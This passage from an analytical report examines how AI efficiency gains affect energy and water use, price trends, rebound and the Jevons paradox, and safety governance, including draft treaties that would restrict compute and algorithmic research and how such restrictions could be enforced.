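The hundredfold difference in that example is a guess, because evidence on agents is thin. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) reviews 75 studies and estimates, from published figures and without new measurements, that an agent can use one to several orders of magnitude more energy than a single answer, depending on how many times it calls models and tools. The paper describes the environmental effects of agents as largely uncharacterised. The public evidence that reasoning models and agents use more energy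 is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much more they use.

### Has the price of a task fallen?

Economists have tried to measure efficiency through prices because, unlike most energy data, prices are public. The estimates differ widely. The main ones come from Epoch AI; from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues; and from Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), heavily revised that November.

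| Source | What the estimate tracks | Yearly fall in price | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to reach a given level of performance | 13-fold (92%) | Since 2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest way to run a whole benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold (80 to 90%) | April 2024 to November 2025 |
| Zhu | List price per token at a given capability | 1.7-fold (40%) | January 2025 to July 2026 |
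| Zhu | List price per completed task at a given capability | No fall established | Varies, up to July 2026 |

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. They kept only the models that no earlier one had beaten on both price and score, and estimated how the price changed at a constant score. With all models included, prices fell only about half as fast. The rate also depended on difficulty. On the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

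Zhu asked how prices moved across the whole market. One way to answer is to follow each model's own price, which fell only 7% a year. This misses most of the change, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. So Zhu scored 782 models on a common scale of capability and fitted the equation

log price = constant + *β* × capability + month effect

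Here *β* is the extra price of a more capable model, and the month effect tracks the price of a fixed capability. The estimated price of a fixed capability fell 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. The estimated price did not fall from January to July 2026.

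The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest models, while Zhu's main index also covers expensive ones. However, Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above each of two fixed capability levels, and those prices fell only 37% and 57% a year. Gundlach and colleagues count every token a model needs, which should make their decline *slower* than a per-token one if models are writing more. Different dates and levels of difficulty probably account for part of the remaining gap, but nobody has reconciled the figures.

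Zhu's estimate is fragile too. Its capability scale relies on ten older benchmarks to link early models to recent ones, and six of those showed signs that newer models may have seen the questions in training. Removing the six hardly changed the models' ranking, but under one common correction for measurement error it reduced the estimated yearly price fall from 53% to 30%. A regulator who limited energy per unit of capability would face the same problem, because the limit would depend on how far apart the models are as well as on their order.

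The data are weakest for the price of a completed task. Zhu reported a result for this price in the first version of the paper, from August 2026, but later withdrew that result. Of the three series in the revised version, two rise and one falls, but all are compatible with no change. The token counts behind them come from a single round of measurement in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to use the same counts for earlier months. Zhu cannot refute Epoch AI's 13-fold figure either, because his per-task data cover just 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's frontier of cheapest options. Resolving the question would require monthly records of token use.

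Even an accurate price would only roughly indicate energy use, because prices include profit margins and list prices leave out private discounts. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the technical part of the price decline by looking only at open-weight models, which many companies compete to host, and dividing out the falling cost of hardware. The remaining decline was about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the underlying estimate as 3.2-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. So a tenfold fall in price does not imply that operators need a tenth of the electricity.

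Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues report that the cost of running the *best* model on a benchmark has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. On the science questions, roughly half the improvement in scores coincided with higher spending. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that over seven years, the number of tokens models generate per task grew about 100,000-fold, and the models grew about 4,000-fold in size.

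The tasks that AI models can complete have grown from ones that take a person seconds to ones that take hours. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argues that models look expensive only because they now finish longer tasks. It estimates that the best models cost about 3% as much as a human on tasks they complete successfully half the time, and that this share has not risen. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that harder tasks often need more steps, whether a person or a model does them. These are good replies to the claim that AI will be unaffordable, but they don't address energy use, because a model's cost can stay at 3% of a person's wages while the electricity it uses per task rises a hundredfold.

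### Why the law ignores inference

Legal thresholds for powerful models count training compute alone. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP of training. This made sense when capability came mainly from a few very long training runs at a few companies, which a regulator could identify before a model reached the public. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that it no longer does, because developers can also raise capability by letting a model reason longer, sample many answers or use tools. Ansari raises the possibility, without measuring it, that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once could require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length.

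Adding inference to the same total would not work well. A model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If it wrote a billion answers of 500 tokens a day, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, whatever the answers were about. An agent that used ten million tokens to break into a computer network would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one five-millionth of that threshold. Cumulative inference compute mostly measures how much a model is used. Compute per task is more closely related to risk, but a hard mathematical proof may take as much compute as a cyberattack.

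Ansari therefore looks for other mechanisms and rates 20 of them for readiness. *Token accounting* would require providers to record the tokens in every request, with separate counts for cached text and hidden reasoning. Ansari rates it deployable because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already keep such counts for billing. But a regulator can convert a token count into compute only if it also knows the model's size, and into energy only if it has data about the hardware. Token accounting would therefore be more useful for comparing customers of one model than for comparing models.

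The major providers also set *rate limits*, which cap how much one customer can use in a given time. As a safety measure, these might slow someone who runs thousands of agents at once, but a user can get around them by spreading the work over several accounts or providers. A limit low enough to stop one dangerous task would also stop much ordinary programming.

Ansari rates *energy monitoring* of individual requests speculative, the lowest rating, because no provider in the survey offers it. That seems too pessimistic. The power meters exist, as Ansari acknowledges, and Google used them to calculate its median. Dividing a machine's energy among the many users in a batch is difficult, but a regulator could set an accounting rule for it. A yearly average for each model and type of task would need much less precision.

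Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms are rated deployable, meaning that some commercial version is already in use, but the rating does not cover whether an outsider could verify the results. The ratings assume that there is a provider, that it cooperates, and that the user has low to medium technical ability. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a capable state that runs its own models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home does not appear in any company's billing records, and quantisation and distillation make running models at home easier every year. The ratings are also mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

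Governments would need different records for energy policy and safety policy. To check a service's efficiency, a government could ask for its yearly electricity use, token counts by type and success rates on sample tasks, without learning anything about individual users. To find a dangerous user, it would need users' identities and a record of what they asked the model to do. Ansari notes that monitoring every query intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring a training run, and that the law on such monitoring lags well behind the technology.

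## Do efficiency gains reduce the total electricity and water that AI uses?

Efficiency gains reduce the total if people respond to cheaper AI by using only a little more of it. If people use a great deal more, the total can rise. It is the product of two numbers:

total energy = number of uses × energy per use

A gain in efficiency reduces the electricity and water needed for each use of AI. It usually lowers the price as well, and people then use AI more. In 1865, as Wiesner and colleagues recount, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient coal engines had increased coal consumption, because they made coal worth burning for more purposes. When this increase in use, known as the rebound effect, outweighs the saving, economists call it backfire, or the Jevons paradox.

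### The arithmetic of rebound

The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is the same at every price, a price cut by a factor of *g* multiplies use by *g*ᵉ. Suppose that a new method cuts both the price and the energy per use by *g*. Then total energy changes by

*g*ᵉ × 1/*g* = *g*ᵉ⁻¹

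For a tenfold gain this is 10ᵉ⁻¹:

| Elasticity | Use | Total energy | Share of the expected 90% saving that rebound cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× | 24% |
| 1 | 10× | 1× (no change) | 100% |
| 1.3 | 20× | 2× | 211% |

Whether *e* is slightly above or below 1 matters a lot for AI, because its efficiency gains compound, but hardly at all for a product that becomes 5% more efficient in a decade. If efficiency rose tenfold each year for three years, total energy use would be 8 times its starting level at an elasticity of 1.3, and about 3% of it at 0.5.

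The price in these calculations is everything the user pays, and electricity is only part of it. Suppose electricity makes up 10% of the price of an AI service, and a new chip does the same work with a tenth of the electricity but costs as much as the old one. The price falls by only 9%. Even at an elasticity of 1.3, use rises by about 13%, so total energy falls by 89%, compared with 90% if use had stayed the same. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the FLOP also saves nine tenths of the chips and of the buildings that house them, so the price can fall by almost 90%. Rebound should therefore be weak for savings in a building's overhead and strong for better algorithms.

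The rebound is smaller when the AI service is only part of what a task costs the user. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on companies that use AI models to evaluate work, warns against assuming that the Jevons paradox always holds. Cheaper evaluation may not lead to much more of it if staff must still review the results, the law limits automation or nobody trusts the model. If the AI service accounts for a fifth of a task's cost to a company and staff time for the rest, making the service ten times cheaper cuts the cost of the task by 18%. At an elasticity of 1.3, the company then does about 29% more of it. If the service also uses a tenth of the energy per task, its total energy use still falls by 87%. As companies automate the reviewing too, the AI service becomes a larger share of the cost and the rebound grows.

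All of this is *direct* rebound, extra demand for the service that became more efficient. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) distinguishes it from *indirect* rebound, a change in demand for other goods. The paper cites a simulation of a 5% efficiency gain in every sector of an economy. Rebound cancelled 30% of the saving in the short run, leaving energy use 3.5% lower, and 50% in the long run, leaving it 2.5% lower.

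AI might indirectly cause large increases and large decreases in energy use. The IEA estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. It also estimates that known uses of AI in industry and elsewhere could save about 3% of final energy consumption by the same year, if companies adopted them widely. The two estimates are similar in size and both are very uncertain, so it is unclear whether the net effect would be to raise or lower energy use.

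### Electricity before and after the AI boom

Between 2010 and 2018, computation grew 6.5-fold, but data centres' electricity use rose by only about 12 terawatt-hours (TWh), to 205 TWh, according to figures that Wiesner and colleagues cite. In 2025 alone, it rose by about 70 TWh, from roughly 415 to 485 TWh, according to the IEA. The figures come from different researchers, but no plausible difference in method would explain such a change in pace.

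According to the IEA, data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and it expects them to use about 3% in 2030. Its projection for 2030 rose during 2026, from 950 TWh to 1,000 TWh in November's *World Energy Outlook*. Asianet Newsable reports in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) that AI facilities account for about three quarters of the expected increase.

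Efficiency kept improving in the second period, with energy per task falling tenfold a year according to the IEA. The change was in demand, and ordinary chatbot questions explain little of it. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centres' electricity consumption. Most of the growth must come from other activities, such as training, video, long reasoning and agents.

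*Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's systemic environmental risks, cites Meta's finding that its electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains because the gains encouraged new uses. This is better evidence of rebound than a national or global total, since the company could see what its engineers did with the spare capacity. It still does not show how much of the growth would have happened without the gains.

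Historical totals have the same weakness. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro, 2025) reports that economic output per kilowatt-hour in England and Wales fell from $0.21 to $0.11 as steam power spread. In the twentieth century, advanced economies produced more per unit of energy, but the world's total energy use still rose because population and production grew faster than efficiency. Some of the rise in energy use was rebound, but a larger population would have used more energy anyway.

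Elasticities calculated from data-centre totals are unreliable. Between 2010 and 2018, energy per computation fell about sixfold while computation grew 6.5-fold. This implies an elasticity of 1.03 if the price fell in step with the energy and lower prices caused all the growth. The true figure was probably lower, because smartphones and video streaming would have increased demand even at constant prices. The same calculation for AI-focused data centres in 2025 gives about 1.2, but this is even less reliable because the tasks changed.

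### Water

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. The IEA compares the heat from a single rack of AI servers to that of 30 gas boilers. *Evaporative* cooling uses little electricity but consumes the water it evaporates. *Dry* cooling relies on fans and refrigeration. It uses very little water but more electricity, especially in hot weather, when air conditioning already strains the grid.

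Google's figures for its median prompt imply about 1.2 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour that the machines use. At that rate, a site whose machines draw 100 megawatts all year would consume about a billion litres. If the operator switched to dry cooling and PUE rose from 1.1 to 1.2 as a result, the site would save almost all of that water but need an extra 88 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year.

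Generating electricity can also use water. If the site's power comes from a steam plant that evaporates 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, the plant already uses about 1.9 billion litres a year to supply the site, more than the site uses for cooling. Switching to dry cooling adds about 175 million litres at the plant, so it saves water overall but moves some of the use there. With wind or solar power, the extra water would be close to zero. A regulator who looks only at the site's water meter, or only at PUE, will misjudge this trade-off.

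The world total for water is less certain than the one for electricity, because it depends on each site's climate, cooling method and power supply. If all data centres consumed as much water per kilowatt-hour as Google's figure implies, they would have used around 400 billion litres on site in 2025. That is probably too high, since many of them evaporate little or no water. The total is also a poor measure of harm, because using a billion litres may cause serious problems in a dry district but matter little beside a large river, and saving water in one river basin does not help another.

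Better chips and algorithms reduce the water used per answer, but the number of answers grows, with the same rebound as for electricity. Measures that save only water should cause much less rebound, because water is usually a tiny part of the cost of computing, so saving it hardly makes AI cheaper. Growth can still cancel the saving. If data centres' electricity use doubles by 2030, operators will have to halve their water use per kilowatt-hour to keep total water use constant.

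### Will demand for reasoning run out?

In November 2025 Wiesner and colleagues argued that the stability of 2010 to 2018 will not return, because reasoning models lack the natural limit on demand that earlier uses of computing had. Their argument has five steps:

1. Data-centre electricity stayed nearly flat in the past because efficiency improved and because each wave of demand (search, social media, video streaming) slowed once people had as much as they wanted.
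2. Direct rebound needs elastic demand as well as an efficiency gain. Saturated markets and the limits of human attention kept demand from being very elastic.
3. The supply of human-written text limited earlier language models. Once models had absorbed most of the good text, extra compute brought smaller returns, and developers turned to leaner designs.
4. Reasoning models escape this limit. They can generate and assess their own training material, and extra compute lets them search further or check their work more often when they answer. As long as more compute gives better results, demand has no saturation point.
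5. Chips and buildings are approaching physical limits, so the large hardware gains that once offset growth will not recur. Software can still improve, but its gains make people run models more.

They conclude that even a tenfold gain in hardware efficiency and a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would probably go into deeper reasoning and wider use, without reducing total energy use. As early evidence, they cite the speed of construction. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claimed to have built its Colossus supercomputer in 122 days, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. A year's output from such a factory, running at full power, would use about 455 TWh a year, almost as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. The factory is so far only an ambition, and heavy investment is evidence of what companies expect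 to sell, not of how customers respond to prices.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which proves less than it seems to. A task can lack a saturation point and still have an elasticity of exactly 1. Capability scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, so suppose that using *F* operations on a task is worth *a* × ln *F* to the buyer, and each operation costs *c*. The buyer does best by choosing *F* = *a*/*c*. If *c* falls tenfold, the buyer purchases ten times as many operations and spends the same amount of money. If energy per operation also falls tenfold, total energy does not change.

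For total energy to rise, either the buyer has to find more tasks to do or the value of the result has to rise faster than the logarithm. Value can rise that fast when a model crosses a threshold, for instance when an agent becomes reliable enough to finish a programming job that it used to abandon. Such thresholds probably explain part of the recent growth in agentic work, but nobody knows how many more there are.

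The fifth step is hard to reconcile with the others, because if efficiency gains are running out, rebound from them will matter less in future and growing demand will raise energy use directly. But Google's 33-fold saving per median prompt in one year suggests that the gains are not running out yet.

Market data give some support to the view that demand will saturate. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. In December 2025 the best available model scored above 0.7 on a capability index, but 90% of the tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. The models used for programming averaged 0.51, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. For translation, at least, more intelligence already seems to be worth little to most buyers.

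In the same data, buyers also moved to more capable models. The model that produced the median token scored 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 by December, and the average price per token stayed about the same even though the price of any given level of capability fell steeply. Customers seem to have spent their savings on better models, as Wiesner and colleagues would predict. Token shares may also be a poor guide to energy use, since the few tokens from the largest models take far more computation than the rest.

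A second reply is that there are not enough chips or power for unlimited growth. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027, and many data centres are waiting for a connection to the grid. These shortages do limit total electricity use, but efficiency is not the cause. When a site has more demand than its power supply can meet, it uses all the power it has, and a more efficient model only lets it produce more answers with the same electricity. The shortages may also ease. Developers in the United States are already building gas-fired plants on their own sites, and the IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of this capacity may power data centres by 2030.

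Others reply that without the efficiency gains, AI would use even more electricity. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (2026) cites figures in which data-centre workload grew by 340% and energy use by only 20 to 70%, and attributes the difference to efficiency. At 2010 efficiency, the computing done in 2018 would have taken about 1,250 TWh, six times what data centres actually used. But nobody would have bought that much computing at 2010 prices, so the fair comparison is with a world in which computing stayed expensive and people used less of it. By the formula above, the gains lowered total energy use if the elasticity was below 1 and raised it if the elasticity was above 1.

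### What is the elasticity?

The evidence is weak. Demirer and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure the effect, using price differences between companies that host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter. From 32,539 daily observations, they estimated how the number of tokens a host sold varied with its price, adjusting for speed, delay and the length of text it accepted.

The first estimate, 0.55, came from comparing different models, but better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Comparing hosts of the same model gave 1.08. The preferred estimate, 1.11, also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. Its standard error is 0.22, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5 and extends both above and below the critical value.

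Switching between hosts is a bigger problem than the interval. When one host cuts its price, it gains customers from other hosts of the same model, which adds nothing to total use, so the elasticity of the whole market must be smaller than the elasticity for a single host. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response may not reflect customers' choices. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of all inference. Demirer and colleagues conclude that their result goes against a Jevons paradox in the short run, but they leave open whether one occurs over several years, as companies find new uses for AI and rebuild their software around it.

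When a model's price falls, switching from other models can easily be mistaken for new demand. From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenAI offered large discounts on two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. Daily use on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Most of the market share that OpenAI gained came from other companies' models. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, moved a demonstration website from a Google model to Luna after a price cut. The move created no new demand, though it may have raised or lowered the site's electricity use, depending on the two models.

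*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market in which the price halves, and presents the resulting elasticity above 1 as confirmation of the Jevons paradox in AI. That result follows from the model's assumptions about buyers, so it is not evidence of how real buyers behave.

A better estimate would need several years of data from the large providers on total use, prices and electricity, including price changes not caused by demand. Until someone has that data, a government cannot assume that more efficient AI will use less electricity in total, and it has no good evidence that efficiency will raise the total. For the next few years, the sites under construction are a better guide to total electricity use than any elasticity. Asianet Newsable reports that the 93 AI data centres the IEA tracks had an estimated potential capacity of 17 gigawatts in September 2026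 and should reach about 50 gigawatts once complete. At full power all year, the completed sites would use about 440 TWh, nine tenths of what all data centres used in 2025.

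## Does greater efficiency make AI safer or more dangerous?

Efficiency gains can bring dangerous capabilities sooner by widening access and by making leading developers' models stronger. How much sooner depends on who has the methods, how much compute they can buy, and whether someone has already published a model that has those capabilities.

### The access and performance effects

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, an investment of *i* dollars yields performance *A*(*H*(*i*)). Give hardware price performance *H* and algorithmic efficiency *A* a date *t*:

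*E*ₜ(*i*) = *A*ₜ(*H*ₜ(*i*))

As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the same investment buys a better model next year, so *E*ₜ₊₁(*i*) > *E*ₜ(*i*) for any *i*. This is the performance effect. It implies the access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less to reach each year. Suppose a dangerous capability appears at performance *q*, which costs *j* dollars to reach today, so that *E*ₜ(*j*) = *q*. Next year, *j* dollars will buy more than *q*. Since performance rises with investment, a smaller sum will buy exactly *q*.

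A large developer therefore reaches the capability first, a mid-sized company later, and a university group or an individual last. By then the large developer has usually moved on to something more capable. The length of the wait is easy to calculate if efficiency grows at a steady rate:

wait in years = log(compute needed today ÷ compute the actor can afford) ÷ log(yearly gain)

If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, an actor who can afford only 10²⁴ needs a hundredfold improvement in methods to reach it on the same budget. That takes about 4.2 years if methods improve 3× a year, 2 years at 10×, and about 1.1 years at 60×, the top of the published estimates. Falling chip prices shorten the wait further for anyone with a fixed dollar budget. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in hardware price performance at about 1.3× a year.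 Combined with 3× from algorithms, that makes 3.9× a year and a wait of 3.4 years.

The wait would be longer if some of the progress depends on scale. If the 3× estimate includes the 63% a year that came from larger scale alone in Gundlach and colleagues' example, an actor aiming at a fixed target gets no benefit from that part. This leaves progress of 3 ÷ 1.63, or about 1.8× a year, and a wait of roughly 7.5 years. Estimates of catch-up progress don't need this correction because they already track a fixed level of capability, which is one reason to prefer them for predicting who will be able to copy today's best models.

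### Do the leaders keep their lead?

A leader who keeps training with 10²⁶ FLOP during the 4.2 years the small actor waits gets the equivalent of 10²⁸ FLOP at today's efficiency. Leaders have also been increasing their compute. If the leader's training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the gap widens from 100× to about 33,000×.

Pilz and colleagues give further reasons to expect the lead to last. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Rich developers can also hire the best researchers and keep their discoveries secret. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing about these aspects of GPT-4 in 2023. Other developers can get secret methods only through leaks, staff who change employers, or independent discovery.

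The leaders' advantage matters less once performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute hardly improves them. A ceiling can also be practical. For example, a voice-controlled device that responds to a fixed list of commands doesn't become more useful when its model gets better at recognising rare words. Near a ceiling, the performance effect does little for the leaders, while the access effect still helps everyone else. A lead still matters in direct competition, such as trading or litigation, where a slight advantage can win most of the reward.

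Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, turn this into a mathematical test. Two developers start with the same compute *C*. Better chips and methods multiply the effective compute of the first by *a* each year. The second also spends more every year, so its effective compute grows by a larger factor, *b*. Let *P* be performance as a function of effective compute. The measure is "meek" if, for all such *a* and *b*,

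*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*) → 0 as *t* grows

Developers with a fixed budget eventually catch up on "meek" measures, but the gap persists on all others, which Fogelson and colleagues call "mighty".

Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up at the same plateau. Under mild conditions, a measure without a limit is meek if and only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*. This is because after *t* years the logarithms of the two amounts of compute are roughly *t* × log *b* and *t* × log *a*. Their ratio settles at log *b* ÷ log *a*, so the gap between the developers on a measure that grows as log log *C* settles at a constant.

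Developers with less compute eventually catch up on loss, but this can still take decades. The Transformer curve from the retraining experiments gives an idea of the timescale. If efficiency improves 3.9× a year for everyone and the leader's compute also grows fourfold a year, the gap in remaining loss widens for about five and a half years, until it equals a quarter of the loss that both started with. After 20 years, the gap is still about 7% of that starting loss. Planners should therefore expect the leader to stay ahead throughout the next decade.

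The same gap in skill can also look small on one measure and large on another. If a model fails at each step of a long task with probability *ε*, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69 ÷ *ε* steps. A small developer's model that fails at 1% of steps can therefore handle tasks of about 69 steps, and a leader's model that fails at 0.1% can handle about 690. If both error rates later fall a hundredfold, the difference between them shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to 0.009, but the leader's model still handles tasks ten times as long.

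Many capabilities become dangerous once a model crosses a fixed threshold. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reliably reproducing a software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. Once a cheap model can do this, the danger remains even if an expensive one can do more. They conclude that export controls on chips can only delay a rival's access to such capabilities. The leaders may keep their advantage in parts of an attack that have no obvious limit, such as the number of targets or how quickly the attacker adapts to the defenders.

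All these waits apply only if the small actor has to train a model. If a leader publishes its weights, or a thief copies them, the wait ends at once. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte. Nobody can recall weights after release. According to Fogelson and colleagues, smaller and cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones within a year. A developer's decision to publish can therefore matter more than several years of progress in training methods.

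### The case for slowing efficiency down

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, assumes that governments may one day decide to stop developing the most dangerous systems, and should keep that option open. Restricting training is easier than restricting use, because training takes large clusters that inspectors can find. The plan Barnett wants to preserve would limit training compute and require monitoring of large clusters.

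Better algorithms undermine this plan in two ways. Models trained with less compute than the limit allows become dangerous, so governments have to lower it. Eventually, dangerous training runs also fit on clusters too small for anyone to find. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, control through compute would probably be infeasible. Barnett rates how hard it would be to undo each of 15 developments that could take this option away from governments. Continued algorithmic progress is "almost impossible" to reverse in this classification, while tampering with chip monitoring is reversible.

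Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so Barnett wants governments to act early. For now, Barnett recommends that they track AI chips, keep the chip supply chain concentrated, develop monitoring technology, track AI capabilities and pursue diplomacy. None of these measures restricts research on efficiency. Such restrictions would come later, although Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would need some.

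A draft treaty from the same organisation sets out what they might look like. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The coalition would halt progress towards it until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades. The draft measures clusters in H100s, an Nvidia chip for AI, and sets these limits:

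| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval, under monitoring and with techniques from an official list |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

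The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about three times as much compute. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, and by the draft's estimate they would take a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore carry out a prohibited run, but only very slowly.

Efficiency gains would soon change this. The two limits are a factor of 100 apart, as in the example above, so after 4.2 years of 3× annual gains, or two years of 10× annual gains, a two-year run on such a cluster would take a week. To keep the limits meaningful, the draft also restricts research.

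### What counts as restricted research

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop such systems
- methods for splitting a training run between scattered sites, or for evading the compute limits
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
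- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A technical body would class each restricted activity as either Controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or Banned. Countries would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. In an emergency, the body's director could change the boundaries immediately for up to thirty days. The United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change after that.

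The fourth item puts the safety and environmental aims in direct conflict. Scher and colleagues would stop work on efficient chips partly because a data centre that draws less electricity is easier to hide. But an energy ministry would want to subsidise a chip that does the same work with half the energy.

The restrictions also cover efficient inference. The article mentions only the compute needed to develop AI systems, but according to the accompanying notes, the ban would have to cover inference algorithms too. A broader version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), restricts improvements to frontier methods that would increase "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Read literally, this could cover a better way of caching text or serving many users in one batch.

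Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. As training requires less compute, inspectors have to find smaller clusters, until even consumer computers become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the invention of the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. And a different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods. They stress that they dislike restricting research and consider it necessary only because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. Readers who think that risk is much lower have little reason to accept the rest of the proposal.

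### Could anyone enforce it?

Small experiments are hard to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study that found about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, so governments would probably also need legal restrictions on research.

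Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the US securities regulator does by paying them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. They could place inspectors inside high-risk companies, as the United States has done at nuclear power plants since 1978. AI systems could read a company's code and report only violations, without revealing trade secrets. Other methods are more troubling, such as monitoring software on researchers' work computers, or lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable. Scher acknowledges that some methods are not ready for use and that others may prove undesirable on closer study.

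Enforcement is easier than the small size of the clusters suggests, because methods for the frontier often need large test runs, which inspectors are more likely to notice, and because the people with the necessary skills probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. The draft treaty also lets inspectors look for the results of illegal research. If a medium-sized training run submitted for approval contains an unknown technique, somebody must have developed that technique. This doesn't help with runs below 10²² FLOP, which nobody has to submit.

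Scher also expects the law itself to deter most people, and guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in the same proportion, the 4.2-year wait would become 42 years at 10% and about 420 years at 1%. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could focus on the most promising ideas. AI systems could also replace the people who stopped. Scher notes that they are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, though monitoring them raises fewer legal objections. Both the guess and the calculation are too rough to support a claim that a ban would last for decades.

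Researchers at MIRI have been inconsistent about whether a halt to dangerous AI development requires a ban on algorithmic research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, describes restrictions on this research as a helpful extension of a halt, but says they may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. In their later work, they are much less confident that a halt could last without such restrictions. Whether the ban is needed matters because it is the most intrusive part of the plan, and controls on chips alone would be easier to enforce and accept.

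### Freedom of research and the lost gains

A ban on publishing and teaching mathematical methods is a serious restriction on speech. As precedent, Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. It remains unclear whether this rule is constitutional. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped it. Scher and colleagues also cite the export rules that limited the spread of cryptography until 1996. Those rules only partly support their case, because the government's attempt to restrict the RSA algorithm failed.

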